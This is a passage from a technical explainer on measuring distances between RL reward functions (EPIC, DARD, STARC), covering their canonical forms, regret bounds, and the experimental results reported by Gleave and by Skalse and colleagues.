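The bonus changed every canonical value in its column because it also affected the averages. For example, the value for moving from A to G fell by 1.3, from 0.67 to −0.63. Gleave and colleagues show that if a reward changes by λ on one transition, from x to x′, the shaping that the canonical form adds changes by at most λ(1 + γp(x))p(x′), where p is the state distribution. If rewards depend on actions, this bound is also multiplied by the probability of the action. In this example, the bound is 3 × (1 + 0.9/3) × 1/3 = 1.3. If the state distribution had given B a weight of 90% and A and G 5% each, the same bonus could have shifted other values by up to 2.8. Gleave and colleagues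 therefore recommend spreading the weight widely, so that no single error distorts the whole comparison.

### Choosing which transitions to cover

The distance depends on the coverage distribution as well as on the two rewards. The distance for the reward with the bonus falls from 0.69 to 0.60 if the coverage distribution gives equal weight to the seven possible moves in the corridor and none to the two impossible ones, while the averages still use all three states.

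Leaving out a state can have a much larger effect. If A is missing from both the averages and the coverage distribution, only moves between B and G remain. The true reward and the reward with the bonus are identical on those moves, so the EPIC distance between them is 0. Yet an agent trained with the bonus would walk from B to A and start shuttling.

As a rule of thumb, Gleave and colleagues say that narrow coverage makes rewards look more similar than they are, and broad coverage makes them look less similar. Very broad coverage gives weight to differences on transitions that will never happen. They recommend covering all plausible transitions, so the designer needs some idea of what might happen after deployment.

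Large tasks have too many transitions to list, so the program estimates the distance from samples. It draws one batch of transitions from the coverage distribution and another batch of states and actions for estimating the averages. It then combines each transition in the first batch with every entry in the second. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 samples in each batch, which gives about a billion combinations. The program can drop the constant γM because it does not affect the correlation, as *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) also notes. That paper uses EPIC to match an agent's previously learned skills to new tasks.

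### Two rewards with the same best route

Gleave and colleagues illustrate the distance with four reward functions for a three-by-three grid. Two of them, Sparse and Dense, assign different values to the moves, but the distance between them is 0 because Dense is a scaled and shaped version of Sparse.

The other two rewards, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy if every move goes where the agent intends, so someone watching trained agents could conclude that the rewards were equivalent. The distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. The difference matters if the agent may slip in the wrong direction. Under Cliff, a fall from the middle row carries a penalty of 4, so when slipping is likely enough, the best policy is to walk along the top row, away from the edge, despite a penalty of 1.

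Something similar can happen in the corridor. The bonus of 2 for moving from A to B was harmless there, but the reward with the bonus has an EPIC distance of 0.56 from the true reward. If the step from B to G fails half the time and leaves the agent in B, going to G from A returns about 10.2, while shuttling returns 10.5. The same bonus then makes the agent shuttle instead of going to G.

EPIC does not use the environment's dynamics, so a larger distance does not necessarily mean more harm in a particular environment. In the original corridor, where no move fails, a bonus of 1.1 for every step that ends in B gives a distance of 0.54, slightly less than the 0.56 for the harmless bonus. Yet with the 1.1 bonus, the agent's best policy is to stay in B and never reach G.

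### How distance limits regret

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small enough distance does guarantee low regret. Let R_A be the reward that matters and R_B the reward used in training. The expected return under R_A that is lost by following an optimal policy for R_B instead of one for R_A satisfies

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R_A‖ × D / (1 − γ).

Here D is the EPIC distance between the two rewards, γ is the discount factor, and ‖R_A‖ is the root-mean-square size of R_A over the coverage distribution. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches the transitions the two optimal policies make. At every time step, neither policy may make any transition with more than K times its probability under the coverage distribution.

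The proof has four steps:

1. Divide each canonical reward by its root-mean-square size. The EPIC distance is exactly half the root-mean-square difference between the two resulting rewards. An average absolute difference is never larger than a root-mean-square one, so these rewards differ by at most 2D on average over the coverage distribution.
2. Neither policy makes any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does, so the expected difference at each time step is at most 2KD. With discounting, the differences over an endless trajectory add up to at most 2KD / (1 − γ).
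3. Regret compares the best return under R_A with the return that the R_B policy gets under R_A. Going from the first to the second by way of the best return under R_B takes two changes of reward, each worth at most the amount in step 2. The total is 4KD / (1 − γ).
4. Converting back to the original scale means multiplying by the size of the canonical form of R_A. The canonical form has four terms, none larger than ‖R_A‖ in root-mean-square size, so its size is at most 4‖R_A‖. This gives the factor of 16.

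Step 1 requires the canonical rewards to average zero over the coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues prove that they do when the current state, action and next state are drawn independently from the distributions used to compute the averages. Skalse and colleagues note that some of EPIC's theoretical results fail if the coverage distribution differs from these.

The bound is very loose. In the corridor, the shuttling policy moves from A to B on its first step with certainty, and the coverage distribution gives that move a probability of 1/9, so K is 9. The size of the true reward is √(1/3), or about 0.58, and dividing by 1 − γ multiplies everything by 10. With a distance of 0.69, the bound is

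16 × 9 × 0.577 × 10 × 0.695 ≈ 577.

The actual regret from A is 9, and no trajectory in the corridor has a return above 10. Using the true size of the canonical reward in step 4, instead of the general limit, lowers the bound only to about 118. To rule out a total loss, the original bound would have to fall below 9, which requires a distance under about 0.011 (a correlation above about 0.9998).

The bound gets even looser in larger environments. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For the three-by-three grid, with five actions and a discount factor of 0.99, the number that multiplies ‖R_A‖ and D can reach 648,000.

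The bound is still useful at small distances. As the distance approaches 0, so does the regret, and with uniform coverage this holds for every set of dynamics, including those of untested environments. The policies in Gleave and colleagues' experiments did far better than the bound guarantees. Skalse and colleagues also dispute whether ‖R_A‖ is the right quantity for judging the size of a loss.

If states and actions are continuous, the bound needs another assumption. An optimal policy might follow a thin line through the space of transitions that random samples would almost never hit. A reward could be wrong by any amount along that line without affecting the distance. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that rewards cannot change faster than a fixed rate between nearby transitions.

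### Comparing rewards when the true one is expensive or unknown

EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. This requires the square root in the Pearson distance. If one reward has a correlation of 0.71 with each of two others, and those two are uncorrelated with each other, then without the square root its distance to each would be about 0.15, and the distance between the other two would be 0.5, which is more than the sum. With the square root, the distances are 0.38 and 0.71, so the inequality holds.

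Gleave and colleagues suggest using this property when the true reward is expensive to evaluate, for example because each transition requires an expert's judgement. A benchmark designer could pay for a limited number of evaluations and use them to build a stand-in that is cheap to evaluate. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, and a learned reward is 0.20 from the stand-in, then the learned reward is between 0.15 and 0.25 from the true one. The designer can check any number of learned rewards against the stand-in without using more expert time, but still needs evidence from the true reward that the stand-in is within 0.05 of it.

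Distances between learned rewards can also be useful during training. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) learns rewards for several competing objectives and includes an EPIC term in its training loss to steer the rewards towards target distances.

When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues propose looking for clusters among the candidate rewards, which requires only the distances between them. Disagreement between candidates is more informative than agreement. If two learned rewards are 0.6 apart, the triangle inequality implies that their distances from the true reward add up to at least 0.6, so at least one of them is 0.3 or more away from it. If two learned rewards are at distance 0 from each other, they are equally far from the true reward, but that distance could be anything from 0 to 1.

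## How DARD and STARC take the environment into account

An agent in the corridor of A, B and G can never move directly from A to G, so the reward for that move doesn't affect what the agent does. The EPIC distance still depends on it. Changing that reward from 1 to 0 leaves every policy's return the same, but the EPIC distance between the old and new reward functions is about 0.29.

The calculation has the same steps as before. The average reward for leaving A falls from 1/3 to 0, and the average over all states falls from 1/3 to 2/9. The canonical values for moving from A to A, B and G become −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. For the moves out of B, and also for those out of G, they become −0.53, −0.23 and 0.77. Multiplying the nine values by those of the true reward and adding up the products gives 1.633, and the squares add up to 2 and 1.913. So

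ρ = 1.633 / √(2 × 1.913) ≈ 0.835, and D = √((1 − 0.835) / 2) ≈ 0.29.

This distance is slightly more than the 0.27 between Path and Cliff, which lead to different behaviour when the agent can slip. Leaving the two impossible moves out of the coverage distribution lowers the distance only to 0.18, because the averages still include those moves.

### DARD

The problem is worse for learned rewards, which are unreliable on transitions unlike their training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The paper proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which avoids most such transitions. DARD keeps EPIC's two stages but changes how the first computes its averages.

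DARD requires a transition model, a program that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. This can be a simulator or a model learned from data, and it only has to predict one step ahead. The canonical form is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here A is a random action, S′ is a state the agent might reach from s, S″ is a state it might reach from s′, and E is the average over all of these. EPIC has the same four terms, but it draws S′ and S″ from one fixed distribution, regardless of s and s′.

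Potential shaping cancels much as it does in EPIC. The second term cancels the potential of s′ but leaves the average potential of S″, and the third cancels the potential of s but leaves the average potential of S′. The fourth term removes both leftovers, but only if it uses the same S′ and S″. Because S″ is a successor of s′, the agent may not be able to reach it from S′, so the fourth term still includes some impossible transitions. The paper acknowledges this but argues that these transitions are still much closer to realistic ones than EPIC's are.

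The corridor has this problem too. If the agent picks each available move with equal probability, then in the canonical value for moving from A to B, S′ is A or B, and S″ is A, B or G. One of the six combinations is the impossible move from A to G, so its reward counts with a weight of 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.15. Over the seven possible moves, the DARD distance between the true reward and the version with the altered impossible move is about 0.07, which is much closer than 0.29 to the correct value of 0.

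The DARD paper identifies two other limitations. DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same after deployment. It also compares each reward with the rewards of nearby transitions, so if these are all nearly equal, the comparison of a learned reward reflects mostly noise. This can happen with robots that act in very short time steps and have a smooth reward, such as the negative distance to the goal.

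### A world with only one path

Skalse and colleagues make several objections to DARD. The last term of its canonical form depends on s and s′ jointly, in a way that potential shaping cannot reproduce. Unlike in EPIC, the canonical reward is therefore not generally a shaped version of the original, and it is unclear whether the two rewards rank policies in the same order. Applying the formula a second time may change the result. There is also no proof that a small DARD distance limits regret.

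They add a counterexample with three states, in which the agent moves from the first to the second, then to the third, then back to the first, whichever of two actions it takes. Two reward functions give 0 for all of these moves. For impossible moves, one gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. The agent earns nothing under either reward, whatever it does, so the distance should be 0. But if all 18 combinations of state, action and next state have equal weight and the discount factor is 0.9, the DARD distance is about 0.998, almost the maximum.

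The example is less damaging than it appears from that number, because its coverage distribution includes impossible transitions. DARD's definition allows any coverage distribution, but its inventors probably wouldn't choose this one. If only possible transitions are included, both canonical rewards are 0 everywhere and the distance is undefined. The objection still holds, however, because the 0.07 in the corridor came from a coverage distribution with only possible transitions.

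### Which rewards rank all policies alike

A distance that ignores every irrelevant difference in a given environment needs a complete list of such differences. Scaling and potential shaping are two of them. Skalse and colleagues call the third S′-redistribution. Two rewards differ by S′-redistribution if, for every state and action, they have the same average over the next states that the action may lead to:

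average of R₁(s, a, S′) = average of R₂(s, a, S′).

Impossible next states have no weight in this average, so their rewards can be anything. The rewards for possible next states can also change, as long as their average stays the same. Suppose the step from B to G fails half the time and leaves the agent in B. The true reward for attempting it is 1 on success and 0 on failure, or 0.5 on average. A reward of 0.5 either way has the same average, and so does 0 on success and 1 on failure. Every policy has the same expected return under all three rewards, although the last one appears to reward failure.

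Two rewards put all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if two rewards agree on this order for one distribution of starting states, they agree for every such distribution.

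EPIC and DARD were designed to remove only the first two differences, and the altered move from A to G is an example of the third.

### Three steps: canonicalise, normalise, measure

Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances, called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), that remove all three. A STARC distance treats a reward function as a list of numbers, one per transition, and compares two such lists in three steps.

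1. **Canonicalise.** Replace each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The replacement must be a linear function of the reward, and the standard version may itself differ from the original only in these two ways.
2. **Normalise.** Divide the standard version by its size, so that scale no longer matters. A reward that is 0 everywhere stays as it is.
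3. **Measure.** Calculate the distance between the two results.

The user can choose among several methods for each step. The size can be the root of the sum of squares, the sum of absolute values, or any other norm (a consistent measure of length). It can also be the gap between the best and worst expected returns, in which case every normalised reward that prefers some policies to others has a gap of 1. The final distance can also be an angle.

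For the first step, the most practical choice is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). It starts from any fixed policy π and the value V(s) of each state under that policy, calculated with the reward in question. The canonical reward is then

c(s, a) = average over S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is a next state that the environment might produce. The result is the same for every s′, so impossible transitions lose their separate rewards altogether.

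Shaping a reward with a potential Φ lowers every value V(s) by Φ(s), so shaping the reward with V as the potential removes any shaping it already contained. Averaging the reward over the next state removes S′-redistribution.

If π is the policy of always staying put in the corridor, the values under the true reward are 0 for A and B and 10 for G. The canonical reward for stepping from B to G is 1 − 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and for stepping back it is 0 − 10 + 0.9 × 0 = −10. Each number is how much the agent's return changes if it makes the move once and then stays put, compared with staying put from the start.

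| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Reward with bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to G | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| G to B | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Stay in G | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shaped reward, the earlier one with potentials of 0, 10/3 and 10/3, has the same canonical form as the true reward. The version with the altered move from A to G also has that form, because the calculation never uses that move. Both are at distance 0 from the true reward.

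The reward with the bonus differs from the true reward by perhaps less than one would expect. The squares in its column add up to 209, and those in the true reward's column add up to 200. Dividing each column by the square root of its sum of squares and then halving the distance between the two gives about 0.10. Yet the bonus makes the agent shuttle between A and B forever and lose its entire true return.

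The result depends heavily on the reference policy. If the policy picks among the available moves at random, the same calculation gives about 0.62, close to the EPIC distance of 0.69. Both 0.62 and the earlier result are valid STARC distances. Skalse and colleagues used a random policy in their experiments because its values are easy to estimate.

In a large environment, a program can train a neural network to estimate V for the fixed policy and estimate the averages and sizes from samples. The program must be able to try actions and observe the results, as in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't need the transition probabilities.

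### The angle between two rewards

Skalse and colleagues also give a geometric explanation of why such distances track regret. Each policy can be described by how often it is expected to make each transition, with later transitions discounted. For an agent that walks from A to G and stays there, these discounted counts are 1 for A to B, 0.9 for B to G and 8.1 for G to G. The expected return is the sum of each count times the reward for that transition, which here is 0.9 + 8.1 = 9.

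Each policy is thus a point in a space with one dimension per transition, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. A policy's expected return measures how far it lies in that direction. The points for all policies form a solid shape with flat sides, and the optimal policy is at the corner furthest in the direction of the reward.

This shape has fewer dimensions than the space that contains it. If the corridor has three actions (left, stay and right), a reward function consists of 27 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state, but the achievable behaviours vary in only six dimensions. Changing the reward function along the other 21 directions does not change the ranking of policies. Three of these directions are potential shaping, with one potential per state, and 18 are S′-redistribution. EPIC's canonical form removes only the three potential-shaping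 directions.

One way to compare two rewards is to project both onto the six dimensions that matter and measure the angle between the projections. If the angle is zero, the rewards rank all policies the same way. If it is 180 degrees, the best policy under one is the worst under the other. Between these extremes, the rewards can rank some pairs of policies differently, and a wider angle allows larger losses when they do. Every STARC distance equals this angle up to constant factors.

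### Sound and complete distances

Skalse and colleagues state two properties a good distance should have. J₁(π) is the expected return of policy π under reward R₁, and J₂(π) is its expected return under R₂.

A distance d is sound if a small distance guarantees a small loss. Formally, there must be a constant U such that, for any two rewards and any two policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

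The left side is the true return lost by relying on R₂ to replace π₁ with π₂. The bracket is the difference in return between the best and worst policies under R₁. The formula applies to any change of policy that does not lower the return under R₂, including a change between two mediocre policies.

A distance is complete if a large distance guarantees that a large loss is possible. There must be a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

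J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

In addition, if neither reward ranks any policy above another, the distance between them must be 0. Without completeness, a designer might reject a harmless reward because its distance from the true one was large.

All STARC distances have both properties in environments with finitely many states and actions. For soundness, suppose two normalised rewards differ by at most x on any transition. Any policy's returns under the two rewards then differ by at most x / (1 − γ), so a change of policy that doesn't lower the return under one can lower it by at most 2x / (1 − γ) under the other. On the original scale, this bound is multiplied by the size of the canonical reward, which is at most a constant times the range of returns because canonicalisation removes irrelevant components that could otherwise make it large.

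The proof of completeness uses the geometric picture. The shape formed by the policies has some thickness in every relevant direction, so a small ball fits inside it. One can then choose two policies on opposite sides of the ball that have the same return under R₂. Under R₁, their returns differ by the length of the projected reward times the ball's diameter times the sine of the angle between the rewards.

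Any two distances with both properties also agree with each other, up to constant factors. Let W be the largest loss possible for a given pair of rewards, as a fraction of the range of returns. If d₁ is complete, then L₁ × d₁ ≤ W. If d₂ is sound, then W ≤ U₂ × d₂. Together,

d₁ ≤ (U₂ / L₁) × d₂,

and swapping the two distances gives a limit in the other direction. (If R₁ is indifferent between all policies, W is undefined, but one can use R₂'s range instead.) So if one distance approaches 0, the other must do so too. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially.

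Distances that agree "up to constant factors" can still differ widely, however. The two STARC distances for the reward with the bonus, 0.10 and 0.62, differ by a factor of six in a world with only three states. For the smaller one, U has to be at least 9.6, because the whole range of returns is lost at a distance of 0.104. With differences this large, two sound and complete distances could disagree about which of two candidate rewards is closer to the true one, and the theorems don't determine which STARC distance to use.

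### Is EPIC's guarantee the wrong one?

EPIC comes with an upper limit on regret and no lower one. Gleave and colleagues argue that no distance between rewards can have a lower limit that holds in arbitrary environments. In their example, the agent moves to a random state whatever it does, so all policies have the same expected return, and regret is zero for any pair of rewards. (This requires that the rewards don't depend on the action itself.)

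STARC is consistent with this argument because it computes distances for a fixed environment, and those distances change with the environment. In the world of random moves, every reward that ignores the action has a canonical form of 0, so the STARC distance between any two of them is 0.

But the argument does not justify every positive EPIC distance between harmless variants. Suppose two rewards are 0 except when the agent takes one particular action in one particular state. The first reward then gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to a second state. The other reward swaps these values. Under both, a policy does better the more often it takes this action in this state, whatever the transition probabilities are. Skalse and Abate point out that the two rewards therefore rank policies the same way in every environment, yet scaling and shaping cannot turn one into the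 other. With two states and two actions, all equally weighted, and a discount factor of 0.9, the EPIC distance between them is about 0.36.

EPIC's equivalence is stricter than requiring two rewards to rank policies the same way. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards differ only by scaling and shaping exactly when they give the same ranking of all probability distributions over trajectories from the same starting state, including distributions that no policy could produce in any environment.

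EPIC's upper limit on the loss is proportional to the size of the reward, while STARC's is proportional to the range of achievable returns. These can be very different. Suppose one reward for the corridor gives 0.01 for each possible step that ends in G, another gives −0.01, and both give 1 for the impossible move from A to G. The EPIC distance is only about 0.017 because the large shared number dominates the correlation, yet the best policy under the first reward is the worst under the second. The STARC distance is 1, the maximum on the scale used above.

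EPIC's limit on regret still holds here, since an agent starting in A can lose at most 0.09. Skalse and colleagues consider this irrelevant because the agent loses everything it could have earned, and the absolute amount depends on an arbitrary choice of units. They prove that, for the same reason, EPIC is not sound in any environment. They are right if the environment is fixed, but the small EPIC distance makes sense if a shortcut from A to G might open one day. An optimal agent would then take the shortcut as often as it could under either reward, and the 0.01 would hardly matter.

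Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC's guarantee extends from optimal policies to any pair of policies, with a single constant that holds for all transition dynamics. The next example rules out a guarantee of this kind for STARC.

### When the dynamics change

Return to the step from B to G that fails half the time, and consider a reward of −999 for success and 1,000 for failure. The average is still 0.5, so this reward and the true one are at a STARC distance of 0. Now suppose that someone oils the robot's wheels and the step succeeds 51% of the time. The average reward for an attempt becomes

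0.51 × (−999) + 0.49 × 1,000 = −19.49,

and the best policy is never to try. Starting from B, the agent loses a true return of about 9.1, which is all that it could have had. The EPIC distance is the same before and after the change. With equal weight on all 27 combinations of state, action and next state, it is about 0.80.

This can happen after any change in the dynamics, however small, because a big enough redistribution can magnify it. Skalse and Abate prove that if two environments have different transition probabilities, every set of rewards that are equivalent in the first contains pairs that are as far apart as possible in the second.

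They prove the same for a change in the discount factor, if the agent's actions have some effect on where it goes. Suppose someone shapes the corridor's reward with a potential of 100 for G and 0 elsewhere, using a discount factor of 0.9, and then trains an agent with 0.99. The shaping no longer cancels, which leaves a penalty of 9 for every step that ends in G, compared with a true reward of 1. EPIC doesn't solve this problem, because its canonical form also assumes a particular discount factor.

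Few designers would write a reward of −999 for success, so the result matters more for rewards that a program infers from behaviour. Behaviour in one environment often provides no evidence about how the reward is distributed over next states. According to Skalse and Abate, this is true of all three standard models of how a person's behaviour relates to their goals. Even perfect data from one environment is then compatible with rewards that would be disastrous in a slightly different one. These have to be ruled out some other way, such as by restricting the rewards that the program considers. If each candidate rewards only a single transition, for example, no two can differ by potential shaping, and the proof about discount factors no longer applies.

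Skalse and colleagues do not regard the dependence on dynamics as a meaningful limitation, because a designer can calculate the distance for the environment where the agent will be used. This works if the designer knows that environment or can collect samples from it. A designer with simulators for several plausible environments can calculate a STARC distance in each and look at the largest. Gleave and colleagues had a harder case in mind, in which the designer has to choose a reward without knowing the deployment environment. EPIC still bounds regret there, but very loosely, and it may reject rewards that would have been harmless.

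## Experiments that test the distances

The theorems about EPIC and STARC allow much more loss at a given distance than actually occurs, so judging how useful the distances are depends partly on experiments. The experiments in the papers that proposed them mostly check whether agents did worse after training on rewards further from the true one.

### Equivalent rewards on a line

Gleave and colleagues began with PointMass, a task simple enough that they knew some of the right answers. An agent on a line accelerates left or right to try to reach the origin. The sparse reward is 1 within 0.05 of the origin, the dense reward adds shaping based on the distance to the origin, and a third reward is minus that distance. Some versions also penalise hard acceleration. The sparse and dense rewards are equivalent when both include this penalty or neither does, and the EPIC distance between them was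 then less than 0.001.

No established method was available for comparison, so the experiments used two new baselines. One, Episode Return Correlation (ERC), calculates the return of each episode in a large recorded set under both rewards, then computes the Pearson distance between the two lists of returns. For one equivalent pair in PointMass, ERC gave a distance of 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.37. PointMass episodes start in different places, so the returns under the dense reward partly reflect where each episode began.

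Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) uses a search to try to remove the shaping. A program rescales and shapes the first reward, using a neural network as the potential, to bring it as close as possible to the second. It then divides the remaining difference by the difference it gets when the first reward is zero everywhere. A perfect search would have given 0 for the equivalent pair, but this one gave 0.58. Both differences come from imperfect searches, so the result can be too high or too low. In two tasks with simulated running robots, it often exceeded its theoretical maximum of 1. In a three-by-three grid, where a program can find the nearest point exactly, NPEC gave much the same results as EPIC, so the search seems to be the main problem.

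ERC had one success, in Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot. EPIC put all running rewards about 0.71 from all backflipping rewards, as if they had nothing in common, but ERC gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction of travel, which is a real similarity. Gleave and colleagues still advise against relying on ERC alone, because shaping can distort its distances.

They also timed each method on 25 comparisons between five PointMass rewards:

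| Method | Time | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, 4,096 samples per batch | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, 32,768 samples per batch | 1 hour 52 minutes | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8 hours 16 minutes | 0.316 |
| Training three policies per reward | 4 hours 6 minutes | – |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 31 hours for NPEC. The most precise version of EPIC took nearly half as long as training the policies. The large time saving comes from the quick version, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

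### Four learned rewards in a maze

In PointMaze, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards for it, one by regression on the true reward values and one from preferences between short stretches of behaviour. They learned the other two with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. One of these depended only on the state, and the other also on the action.

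They measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, using transitions from an agent that acted at random, from an expert, and from a mixture that switched between the two with 5% probability at each step. They then trained new agents on each reward in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, where a policy from the original maze would run into it. They averaged the agents' returns under the true reward over nine runs.

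| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

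The two rewards with small distances produced good agents in both mazes, and the two with large distances produced bad ones. Of the two with small distances, the preference reward was about twice as far from the true reward as the regression reward, but agents trained on it did better in the new maze and even outperformed agents trained on the true reward. No policy can beat the optimal one under the true reward, so that last result must be due to how training went.

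Four rewards in two clear groups are weak evidence that distance predicts return. Gleave and colleagues provide more evidence by measuring distance and regret at successive checkpoints while the rewards were still being learned, and finding that the two rose and fell together.

AIRL trains a policy, called the generator, alongside the reward. The generators for the two AIRL rewards did well, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, yet new agents trained on the finished rewards failed. The rewards were apparently reasonable on the transitions the generators produced but wrong elsewhere. Someone who judged the rewards by watching the generators would have accepted both.

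### Coverage and the Mirage reward

Changing the coverage distribution altered the EPIC distance of each learned reward by less than a factor of two and never changed their order. The NPEC and ERC baselines were much less stable. Under random coverage, the NPEC distance of the state-only AIRL reward was 96 times that of the preference reward, but under expert coverage it was twice as large. The same ratio for ERC fell from 22 to about 1.5.

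EPIC was less reliable when Gleave and colleagues deliberately chose bad distributions. One confined a randomly acting agent to a tiny square that did not contain the goal. Under it, the distance of the regression reward, which had produced good agents, rose to 0.705, above the 0.558 of the worse AIRL reward. They write that the order changed under only one of their four bad distributions, but their figures show that the two AIRL rewards also swapped places under a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal.

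They also designed a reward, Mirage, to defeat all of these methods. It is identical to the true reward except near one state, the "mirage", where it pays more than at the goal. Agents trained on it had a true return of −30.4, about as bad as with the worst AIRL reward. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was

- 0.017 under random coverage,
- 0.00005 under expert coverage, and
- 0.397 under the mixture.

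Random coverage would thus have made Mirage look better than any of the learned rewards, and expert coverage would have made it look perfect. The mirage is far from the start, on the other side of the wall, so an agent acting at random rarely gets there, and an expert has no reason to go. The mixture reaches it because expert actions take the agent past the wall and random actions make it stray.

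Gleave and colleagues point out that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including the rollout method, can judge it only on the transitions the method visits. But training steers an agent toward high reward, so it is likely to find a state that is rewarded too highly. The rollout method exposed Mirage, while two of the three coverage distributions missed it. The mixture happened to suit this maze, but it too would have missed a mirage in a corner that neither policy comes near.

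### Learned rewards on impossible transitions

The PointMaze rewards were a fairly easy case for EPIC. The true reward there doesn't depend on the next state, so the learned rewards depended little on it. EPIC pairs states with next states the agent could never reach from them, so these pairs had little effect on the results. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* tests EPIC and DARD in two tasks where such pairs matter more. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting balls that move randomly. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm has to touch a target.

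The table gives distances from the true reward under random coverage, and the average true return of five trained agents.

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible moves | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
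| Regression on shuffled transitions | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression on real transitions | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The reward with noise on impossible moves is harmless, because no agent ever encounters the noise. In Bouncing Balls, its EPIC distance is 0.642, the same as the Pearson distance computed without canonicalisation. The averages that EPIC uses to cancel shaping presumably consisted almost entirely of noise.

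The two rewards learned by regression show the same effect. They used the same kind of neural network and produced equally good agents in Bouncing Balls. The only difference was that one network was trained on shuffled data, with actions and next states paired at random, much as EPIC pairs them. Its EPIC distance was 0.014, against 0.690 for the network trained only on real transitions. This gap is partly by design, because the researchers gave the Bouncing Balls networks inputs that they expected to cause errors on impossible moves. In Reacher, where the networks received the plain state and action, the gap was smaller but still large.

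The only learned reward that led to bad agents was also in Reacher. Agents trained on this preference reward earned 32.8, compared with 82.3 for those trained on the regression reward, yet EPIC put the preference reward slightly closer to the true one. DARD ranked the two correctly, but their distances differed by only 0.014, which is too little to indicate a 60% lower return.

DARD also worked with transition models learned from data. The distances hardly changed, except in Reacher under expert coverage, where the distance of the regression reward fell from 0.184 to 0.143. Most transitions there end close to the target, but the learned model tended to predict that the arm would move too far and end up clearly outside the target zone. Rewards are easier to predict outside the zone, so the model's errors made the regression reward look better than it was. A transition model trained on few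 car crashes could hide a faulty crash penalty in the same way, unless the coverage distribution itself contains crashes.

DARD did badly in PointMaze. It measured a distance of 0.195 between a reward learned by regression and the true reward, compared with 0.015 for EPIC. DARD is known to work poorly when time steps are very short, as they are in PointMaze. With steps five times as long, the DARD distance fell to 0.016.

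### STARC in random environments

Skalse and colleagues ran a much larger test on artificial tasks. They generated random environments with 32 states and four actions, and compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards. For each pair, they measured the regret under one reward from following a policy that is optimal for the other, and checked how closely 223 measures correlated with it. Most of these measures combined a canonical form, a way of normalising and a way of measuring the difference.

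The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance that uses Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL) with the same normalisation and measure. Based on the squared correlations, EPIC and DARD each account for about 61% of the variation in regret, and STARC for about 73%. Using sums of absolute values instead of squares in the STARC distance raised its correlation to 0.873.

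The choice of measure could matter far more than the canonical form. With EPIC's canonical form, one version based on the largest difference had a correlation of 0.052. VAL was less sensitive to the measure, and did better than EPIC's form in 40 of the 42 combinations of normalisation and measure.

The set-up favoured STARC in two ways. Skalse and colleagues measured regret in the same environment for which they had calculated the distance, so the test did not measure how well EPIC handles changes in the dynamics. They also used uniform distributions over states to calculate EPIC and DARD. Each action in these environments leads to only a few states, so most of the transitions covered were impossible.

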